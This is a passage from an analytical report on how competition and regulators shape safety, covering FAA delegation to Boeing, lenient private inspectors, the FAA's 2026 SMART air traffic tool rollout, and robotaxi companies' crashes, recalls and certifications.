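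Delegation therefore helps explain why the FAA approved the aircraft, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agency let it keep flying after the first crash. The case also complicates the idea, from the earlier worked example, that companies rush because others bear much of the cost. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The risk of such a loss did not make Boeing careful, probably because the people who could have prevented the crashes either did not believe a crash was likely or did not say that it was.

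### Delegation after the crashes

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. The practical argument for keeping it is strong. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Airliner accidents also became much rarer over the decades in which the FAA delegated more. This decline doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because aircraft were improving for many other reasons, but it would be hard to explain if delegation usually led to disaster.

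In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened the rules. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine a company that interferes with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA can delegate findings about a new critical feature, it must review the assumptions behind that feature, including how quickly pilots will react.

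The law also created an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that a reorganisation had made it harder for managers to punish employees who acted for the FAA. However, Boeing could still retaliate through those employees' pay and ranking for layoffs, which makes a rule against pressure difficult to enforce.

A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused doorway had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out its bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed poor training and supervision at Boeing and ineffective inspections by the FAA. By then, the FAA had already taken back the authority to issue each new 737 MAX's airworthiness certificate, the final approval before delivery. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the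 two taking alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore check whether Boeing's inspectors find as many faults in their weeks as its own do in theirs. Boeing's wider authority to act for the FAA was renewed for three years from June 2025.

After bird strikes in 2023, the inspector general's auditors examined how the FAA had handled a risk involving a device in the 737 MAX's engines. They reported in April 2026 that the agency had largely followed its policies, but that its review board had not fully resolved several of the accident investigators' concerns, according to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026).

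An AI supplier would probably have an even greater information advantage over its regulator than Boeing had over the FAA. An FAA engineer who had read the MCAS design could have seen that it relied on one sensor. Nobody can read a neural network that way, so the regulator depends more on tests, which the supplier usually chooses, runs and reports.

### Inspectors who need customers

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. Drivers choose the garage, and most want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, after allowing for differences between the cars. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state capped the price of a test, so garages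 could not easily compete on price, and some seem to have competed by being lenient.

The researchers didn't assign competitors to garages at random, and something else about crowded areas might explain part of the difference. But an earlier study of California by the economist Thomas Hubbard supports their explanation. It found that drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Both studies concern emissions tests, where the driver gains from a false pass and other people breathe the fumes. Drivers may want a more honest inspection of their brakes, because faulty brakes endanger them too.

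An experiment in India gives stronger evidence about the cause. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't separate the effect of taking away the factory's choice of auditor from the effect of the rechecks.

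Shipping has the same arrangement worldwide. A shipowner can choose which country's flag a ship flies, and that country sets and enforces most of the ship's safety rules. Many flag states leave the inspections to classification societies, which the owner also chooses and pays. An owner who dislikes an inspection result can look for another society or another flag.

In 1998, the owner of the tanker *Erika* moved it from the classification society Bureau Veritas to another, RINA. In December 1999, the ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. A French court convicted RINA in 2008 over its inspection of the ship, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. One case doesn't show how often owners look for lenient oversight, but in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) found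 that ships that did badly in port inspections were more likely to change flag or society. Some of those ships may have changed because they were sold to new owners with other preferences.

Competition between registers hasn't led them all to the lowest standard, though. Liberia and the Marshall Islands compete hard to register ships from all over the world, yet both have long been on the "white list" of flags with good inspection records in European and North Atlantic ports. An important reason is that port authorities inspect foreign ships whatever flag they fly, can detain unsafe ones, and inspect ships from badly performing flags more often. A lenient flag can therefore delay an owner's ships and cost money. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric Analysis on the Effect of Port State Control Inspections on the Probability of Casualty*, estimated that one inspection can lower a ship's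 chance of a very serious accident by about 5%.

The major classification societies have also made it harder for owners to escape a ship's bad record by switching societies. The old society must pass on the ship's history, and the new one must make sure overdue repairs are done.

Port inspectors are good at finding corroded steel and missing lifeboats, but they would have much more trouble with navigation software that fails once in a thousand crossings. Port inspection, shipping's best protection against lenient certifiers, may therefore work badly for AI. Classification societies will have to find these faults instead, and they are learning by working with their customers, as ABS is in the study of an unmanned bridge. This work gives a society knowledge it couldn't easily get otherwise, but if ABS ever has to refuse approval, it will disappoint companies that have been its partners for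 years and could take the ship to another society.

### The FAA's SMART tool

The FAA has no competitors, but it can still have reasons to hurry. It runs the air traffic service, and politicians, airlines and passengers all want fewer delays. It is also short of controllers. GAO reported in December 2025 that the FAA had about 6% fewer than ten years earlier, while flights using the system had grown by about 10%. Congress had provided $12.5 billion that year for new equipment, and the administration wanted results.

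The FAA's main AI project is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where flights will exceed the airspace's capacity. Airways Magazine's *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment* cites testimony by FAA administrator Bryan Bedford that the system adjusts departure times, routes and the times at which flights pass certain points. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA can consider such changes hours or days ahead.

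Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence worked on competing versions. The two companies that commented said the aim was to reduce delays, not to replace controllers' moment-to-moment decisions, according to E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*. In June 2026, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence. The 12-year, $875 million award covers both SMART and the larger traffic-management platform it is part of.

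SMART supports decisions made by people. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

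A bad recommendation would therefore usually cause a delay. It could do more harm if it sent too many flights towards a busy sector or a growing storm, because the controllers there would have to sort out the traffic while working at their limit. Three groups could catch the mistake before that happened, unless each relies on the others to check, as in Rasmussen's account.

#### The launch and the objections

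The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that it started in "a limited mode". Three days earlier, the FAA's newsroom had still given the launch date only as autumn. One week earlier, GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) had criticised the FAA for speeding up its wider modernisation without a reliable cost estimate or an integrated schedule.

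Airlines had been uneasy beforehand. On 10 September, Bedford met the heads of the major passenger airlines to discuss using software to overhaul flight scheduling (Shepardson, 2026, *US FAA head meets with airline CEOS*). CAPA's *FAA Administrator* reported that Bedford has also had to say that SMART is not meant to "nationalise" their schedules. Airlines have a commercial interest in those schedules, since moving a flight by 20 minutes can break passengers' connections and help a rival. Airline officials also had doubts about the tool itself, and told Politico that it wasn't ready to transform flight operations immediately.

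On launch day, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend SMART. According to *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026), Beyer said that controllers had been neither consulted nor trained, while the FAA said that staff review every recommendation. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of these concerns by 2 October.

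A week later, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), cites several sources who said frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. It also warns of automation bias among overworked staff. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use, and they asked what the FAA would measure, who would judge the results and what would count as success.

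On 10 November, day 50 of the 90, the FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle traffic between airports. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the agency said in its announcement that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, but did not answer the questions about testing and training.

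Three days later, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That is a good reason, and nobody has published evidence to the contrary. Still, 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had received no substantive proof of validation before the expansion. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), they also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the expansion. They had asked for an audit in October and wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

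| Question | The FAA's public answer by 24 November |
|---|---|
| Does SMART control aircraft? | No, it makes recommendations |
| Who decides whether to follow them? | Local managers, after two earlier reviews |
| Did it cause the ground stop? | No |
| What does it save? | About 10 minutes and 80 gallons per rerouted flight |
| How did the FAA test it for safety? | None in the expansion announcement |
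| How did it train staff? | None in the expansion announcement |

#### How much the early results show

The savings matter financially to airlines, but they are small so far. Over 50 days, 180 flights saved about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day at airports that together handle around 2,000 daily take-offs and landings. The FAA also hasn't said how it estimated what would have happened without SMART, or whether moving one flight delayed another.

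None of these figures measures safety. If one recommendation in 200 would create a dangerous situation, the chance of seeing no such case in 180 flights is 0.995^180, or about 41%. A trouble-free trial of this size would therefore rule out a very bad tool but not a moderately bad one. The remaining 40 days would have added only about 144 flights at the same rate. The FAA could have learned more by testing SMART on old data from storms and equipment failures, which the lawmakers asked about. It may have done so without publishing the results.

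There is a good case for the FAA's approach. The agency started in one region, kept people in charge of every decision and can presumably switch the tool off, since the older systems still work. If SMART relieves controllers of avoidable congestion, waiting would also carry a safety risk. The weak point is the expansion during the evaluation, because a trial can only protect the rest of the country if its results come before the decision to expand.

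The critics have political motives of their own. Those who signed the November letter were all Democrats questioning a Republican administration. But many of the October questions concern steps already in federal procedures. The lawmakers asked whether the air traffic service had completed a risk assessment under its own safety management system, and whether anyone had waived or shortened a review to meet the launch date. They also pointed to a White House memorandum that classes AI in traffic control as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before use, have its effects independently reviewed and train its operators. If the FAA did this work, publishing the documents would settle much of the dispute.

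#### Who oversees the FAA?

A separate office within the FAA oversees its air traffic service, but both answer to the same administrator, who unveiled SMART with Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy. An FAA safety official who wanted to delay the launch would have had to oppose a promise made by both leaders. Duffy had said SMART would "slash those frustrating delays" and lower travel prices. Many other countries avoid this conflict by having separate organisations run and regulate air traffic control. In Canada, a private non-profit company runs it and the transport ministry regulates it.

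The collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows that the FAA can miss dangers in its own service. An army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National. The NTSB found that FAA data from late 2021 to the end of 2024 included 85 cases in which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within about 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In January 2026, the board blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to the approach path and for failing to act on the data. SMART was not involved. The FAA might have missed the pattern even with an independent regulator, but that regulator would have had less reason to leave the route alone.

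Outside bodies check the FAA, but usually after the event. FedScoop reported that the inspector general recently examined the agency's 45 most critical air traffic systems and found that it had failed to put basic security controls in place. Auditors can embarrass the FAA into acting, but they can't stop it from using a piece of software. Congress can withhold money or change the law, but that takes months or years. In autumn 2026, nobody outside the administration had the power to stop SMART before day 50.

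### When strict oversight delays safer equipment

A regulator can also do harm by blocking safer technology. Adaptive headlights dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers and keep the rest of the road brightly lit. European drivers had them for years while an American rule written for ordinary high and low beams kept them off US roads. Toyota asked NHTSA in 2013 to change the rule, and the agency did so in 2022, after Congress had ordered it to. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the European lights lit the road as much as 86% better than American low beams when another car was approaching. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Better headlights would probably have prevented some of these deaths over those nine years, but nobody knows how many.

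Regulators are rarely blamed for deaths that a delayed system would have prevented, because those deaths look like ordinary accidents. But if a regulator approves a bad system, investigators will find the approval on file. Officials who want to protect their careers therefore have a reason to ask for another year of data, even when the data they have are good enough.

Strict oversight can also push companies towards a less safe design. Regulators examine an entirely new aircraft more thoroughly than a new version of an old one, which is one reason manufacturers keep revising old designs. Boeing obtained an exception for the 737 MAX from a newer rule on how warnings should appear to pilots, after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. In both 737 MAX crashes, the crew faced several confusing warnings at once. Similarly, if a regulator demands two years of tests for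 a new AI system but lets updates through unchecked, suppliers will release their new systems as updates.

Understaffing was as much to blame as strict rules in the headlight case, since a small staff took five years to propose a change that few people opposed. An understaffed regulator can be slow both to approve a good product and to notice a bad one. Hiring more engineers would help with both, while loosening the rules would only speed up approval.

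## How have robotaxi companies behaved under competition?

Uber, Cruise, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have all put self-driving cars on American streets and competed to build a robotaxi business. They wanted the same customers and answered to many of the same agencies, so their histories are a rough test of whether competition makes an operator careless. Uber and Cruise each had a crash that killed or badly hurt a pedestrian, and both programmes later ended. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox are still operating. NHTSA has open inquiries into Waymo and Tesla, which means only that it is collecting evidence.

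### Uber's crash in Tempe

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said in 2016 that the company would be left behind if it took no part in driverless cars. The worry was reasonable, since a rival that didn't pay drivers could undercut Uber's fares. That December, California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them.

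Soon after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber had wanted to open a driverless service in Arizona by the end of 2018, and that staff were preparing a demonstration ride for its new chief executive. The cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the person behind the wheel.

The NTSB, which investigated the crash, described three of Uber's decisions in its 2019 report. First, in autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, so the person behind the wheel also had to record how the software behaved. Second, Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Third, Uber programmed its software to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent stops. The person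 behind the wheel was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no warning until the second had passed.

One of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before sounding an alarm. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone streaming a television show.

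Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Arizona's authorities knew almost nothing about these decisions because they hadn't asked. NHTSA had invited developers to publish a voluntary safety assessment, but Uber hadn't published one. Inside Uber, a manager named Robbie Miller wrote to executives five days before the crash that the test cars were having too many collisions and that some of their drivers seemed poorly trained, according to the news site The Information.

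The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department and an inadequate safety culture at Uber, whose self-driving unit had no safety manager. Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on. In December 2020, it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, a start-up, and to invest $400 million in that company.

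The deadline and the removal of the second employee are both on record, but no published document shows that one led to the other. Using one person per car lets a company drive more miles with the same staff, which helps it meet a deadline. But it also saves wages, which would appeal even to a company with no rivals. Uber said that the second employee's job had been to record data rather than to watch the road.

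### Cruise's collision and what it left out

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, competed with Waymo in San Francisco. GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023, a state commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in the city at any hour, although city officials complained that the cars were obstructing fire engines. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had Cruise halve its fleet there. Cruise continued to expand elsewhere.

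On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over, as its engineers had designed it to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise told the authorities after the crash. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the day after the crash. Cruise's staff tried to show officials the full video, expecting them to see the dragging without having it explained, but connection problems interrupted the video and nobody from Cruise pointed the dragging out. The company's first written crash report to NHTSA didn't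 mention it either. Quinn Emanuel found that managers had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise instead of the human driver, who had fled.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days the company stopped all its driverless cars in the United States. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

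Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. The firm was working for Cruise and its owner, GM, so its favourable conclusion about intent deserves more caution than its criticism. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. A month later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

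Competition explains Cruise's fast expansion fairly well. The New York Times reported, from interviews with people who knew the company, that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller rival Lyft. Competition explains the software's mistake less well, because the mistake followed an unusual sequence of events that another year of testing might not have included. Cruise's silence doesn't prove much about competition either. A company with a rival has more to lose from a suspended permit, but a monopoly would also want to keep its permit.

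### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but its cars have repeatedly broken the rule against passing a school bus while children are getting on or off. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an evaluation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very likely been other such incidents.

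The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases that school year of Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses. It asked Waymo to stop driving during usual student pickup and drop-off times. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would pause, had a software fix or would file a recall. District officials said that Waymo refused to pause, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Waymo Recalls 3,067 Robotaxis Over Software That Passed Stopped School Buses*. ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) confirms that the cars stayed on the road.

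Waymo relied on new software instead. When it filed a recall for 3,067 cars in December, all of them had already received the update by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). But the district recorded another violation on 1 December, according to the trade publication CBT News.

A remote assistant's error contributed to a later violation. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No". Waymo's software can reject such advice, but the car followed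 it and drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

Later that month, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's school bus fix had worked. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny. The post also notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

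Without that total, outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The violations in Austin and elsewhere show that it didn't fully solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. If there were 20 violations in the three school months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have halved, from 6.7 to 3.3. NHTSA would also need to allow for changes in how far the cars drove and how carefully schools recorded violations.

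#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's internal committees can restrict its cars, and did so in 2026. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA (2026), its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after several events, and its Safety Board asked for more information on how the cars behaved around construction zones. The board decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

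The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. On 10 November, a Waymo car used the shoulder of a freeway to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

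Starting 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and had restricted it in other states while evaluating its performance. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

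If the safety committee knew about the first eight incidents by 6 November, it had good reason to halt freeway trips before the three incidents on 9 November. The recall shows that the incidents happened, but not when the committee learned of them.

There is general evidence of commercial pressure on Waymo. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, around the time of the 2025 recall, the company was planning to enter Las Vegas, Detroit, Miami and other cities. In October 2026 there were reports that it would expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. Stopping service at school times would have lost fares during the morning rush. But the published recall and inquiry documents don't give commercial pressure as the reason Waymo kept driving. It may have believed that the update would work, or that removing its cars would put more human drivers near the schools.

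### Tesla's Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency wants to examine the data and process behind the certification, including how much Tesla relied on its determination that some standards didn't apply.

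Tesla had a strong commercial reason to self-certify the Cybercab. A company whose vehicle doesn't meet federal safety standards can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but that would have limited Tesla to a small production run. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that chief executive Elon Musk's plans depend on making Cybercabs by the millions.

On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath, with possible penalties of up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). One question was about a standard that requires drivers to work the brakes with a foot control. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered but marked the entire file confidential. Passengers, researchers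 and rival companies therefore cannot study the reasoning Tesla gave NHTSA.

A brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives, and in June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for such vehicles (Alvarez, 2026, *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*). A finding that Tesla broke the current rule would therefore not show that the Cybercab is dangerous. The audit is about certification, so passing it would not show that Tesla's software drives well either.

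The public has little evidence on how Tesla's robotaxi software drives. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. Outsiders also can't compare Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's, because they don't have Tesla's driverless mileage.

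### Zoox's exemption

Amazon's Zoox at first did much the same as Tesla. In 2022, it certified its own robotaxi, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA questioned whether the certification was valid. The inquiry lasted more than two years and ended in August 2025, when NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and the company agreed to remove its statements that the vehicle met all the standards. Zoox then gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. It has also recalled its software, after a robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas in April 2025.

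On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced the first commercial exemption for a driverless passenger car. It lasts two years and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Tosin Akintola in the magazine Reason. NHTSA also plans to adapt its oversight as Zoox's technology advances, which could let the agency tighten or relax its checks as it learns how the cars behave. Akintola worries that NHTSA could instead build its rules around the first company it approved, putting later ones at a disadvantage.

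Zoox received its commercial exemption five weeks before Tesla launched without one. The exemption limits Zoox to 5,000 vehicles over two years, while Tesla has no such limit unless NHTSA rejects its certification of the Cybercab. If the agency lets that certification stand, or takes another two years to decide, Zoox will be at a disadvantage for having accepted a limit. Other companies would then have a reason to launch before settling with NHTSA whether they need an exemption.

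### Comparing the five

| Company | Documented pressure | Main decision | What overseers knew | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Plan for a driverless service by the end of 2018 | Put one employee in each test car instead of two | Almost nothing, as Arizona didn't ask | One death; programme handed to Aurora |
| Cruise | GM's revenue forecast; rivalry with Waymo | Expanded quickly, then failed to point out the dragging | The crash, but not at first the dragging | One serious injury; GM withdrew |
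| Waymo | Expansion to new cities and a larger fleet | Kept driving at school times while changing its software | Violations reported by the media and a school district | Inquiry into the fix is open |
| Tesla | Plan to make millions of Cybercabs | Certified the car itself | That Tesla had certified it, but not on what grounds | Audit is open |
| Zoox | Little on record beyond its wish to enter the market | Accepted a limited exemption after certifying its vehicle itself | What it learned in an earlier inquiry and from Zoox's application | Permission for up to 2,500 vehicles a year |

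All five companies had rivals, so competition alone can't explain why some did worse than others. Its influence is easiest to see in launch dates, fleet sizes and Tesla's choice of legal route, matters that companies discuss with investors and journalists. It is much harder to see in the decisions that directly affected safety, such as Uber's one-second wait before braking, which engineers had a technical reason for.

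People often attribute a motive to a company after it has an accident. Knowing that Uber had a deadline and that a pedestrian died, they may read every saving the company made as an attempt to beat its rivals. The same saving at a company that had no accident would look like ordinary management. A message from the time, showing that a manager accepted a known risk in order to launch before a competitor, would be better evidence. No such message has appeared in the published investigations of these five companies, but investigators look mainly for the causes of a crash and may not ask about rivals.

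The evidence about oversight is more consistent. In the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases, the company had important information before its overseers did. Arizona hadn't asked Uber for it, Cruise failed to point it out, and NHTSA read about Waymo's first known school bus violation in the media. Permits also let California act faster. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its crash and restricted Waymo two days after the incidents of 9 November. NHTSA took nearly 13 months to go from its first evaluation of Waymo and school buses to its inquiry into the fix, and Waymo's cars were driving past schools in the meantime. NHTSA had more to prove, because it was gathering evidence that could support a national recall.

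### Other explanations

Safety culture may matter more than competition. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager, while Waymo had a committee that took its cars off freeways before any regulator ordered the ban in November. But investigators usually judge a company's culture after something has gone wrong, when they are looking for faults, and nobody has inspected all five companies in the same way.

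Funding may also explain the difference. Uber lost about $4.5 billion in 2017 and had good reason to hurry, whereas Waymo and Zoox have two of the world's richest companies behind them. This would fit the finding that financial trouble makes some small airlines less safe. But Cruise also had a wealthy owner, GM, and still had the crash and submitted incomplete reports. A rich owner may give a company time to be careful, or may expect it to grow quickly.

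The companies' technology also differs. Waymo started work on driverless cars in 2009, six years before Uber, and its current cars use much newer software than Uber had in 2018. Some of the improvement since then would probably have happened whichever companies were competing. Sensors explain less of the Tempe crash, because Uber's car detected Herzberg in time to stop but its software misclassified her.

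State rules also seem important, but comparing crashes in strict and lenient states would not easily separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the companies each state attracts. Uber's fatal crash happened in Arizona, which required no permit, but Uber had gone there to avoid California's rules, so the weak oversight was partly its own choice. Cruise's crash happened in California, which has some of the strictest rules in the country.

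### Why five companies are too few

Nobody has measured the competitive pressure on these five companies. Even if Uber and Cruise, which had the worst crashes, were found to be under the most pressure, that would be weak evidence of a link. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so the match would occur by chance one time in ten.

These companies are also an unrepresentative group, since Uber and Cruise are famous because of their crashes. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, competed with several of the same rivals and had no crash like Uber's. It closed in 2022 when its owners stopped funding it. Including Argo and other forgotten companies might make competition look less dangerous, or it might show that a company can lose to its rivals by being careful.

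The remaining companies also cannot be ranked by their number of serious crashes. Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles, while the Cybercab had been in commercial service for only three months by early December 2026. The Cybercab could easily go a few months without a serious crash even if it were considerably more dangerous than a human driver.

A stronger test would follow the same company in many cities and check whether it assigned fewer people to supervision, shortened its trials or committed more traffic violations per mile after a rival arrived than before. Waymo's rivals would first have to publish their mileage and staffing, and none has a commercial reason to do so alone.

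## How do regulators control the pace of adoption?

A robotaxi company that launches before its rivals gains customers, driving data and publicity. Regulators influence how fast it moves mainly by deciding what it must show before it launches. In the United States, it has to show federal officials almost nothing about how well its cars drive. New United Nations rules would require far more, but no country applies them yet. In aviation, an airline that wants to fly with fewer pilots must prove that this is as safe as flying with the usual number. However, it may be able to let AI write its crew rosters without showing its regulator how the software works.

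### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. Manufacturers had feared that other countries would block vehicles developed for one market, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules set a general safety goal rather than a numerical threshold. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

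The manufacturer must first have a safety management system that covers the product from design until long after sale, with regular internal and independent audits, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The manufacturer must also define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, including road types, speeds, weather and light.

The manufacturer then writes a safety case. For example, to support a claim that the car always stops for a loading school bus, it would list what could go wrong, such as a truck hiding half the bus or low sun washing out its lights. It would explain how the system deals with each problem and attach the evidence.

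That evidence comes from three kinds of test. A simulation can run the school bus scene thousands of times with small changes, a track test shows whether a real car brakes in time, and driving on public roads exposes situations that nobody thought of. The manufacturer has to show that its simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence.

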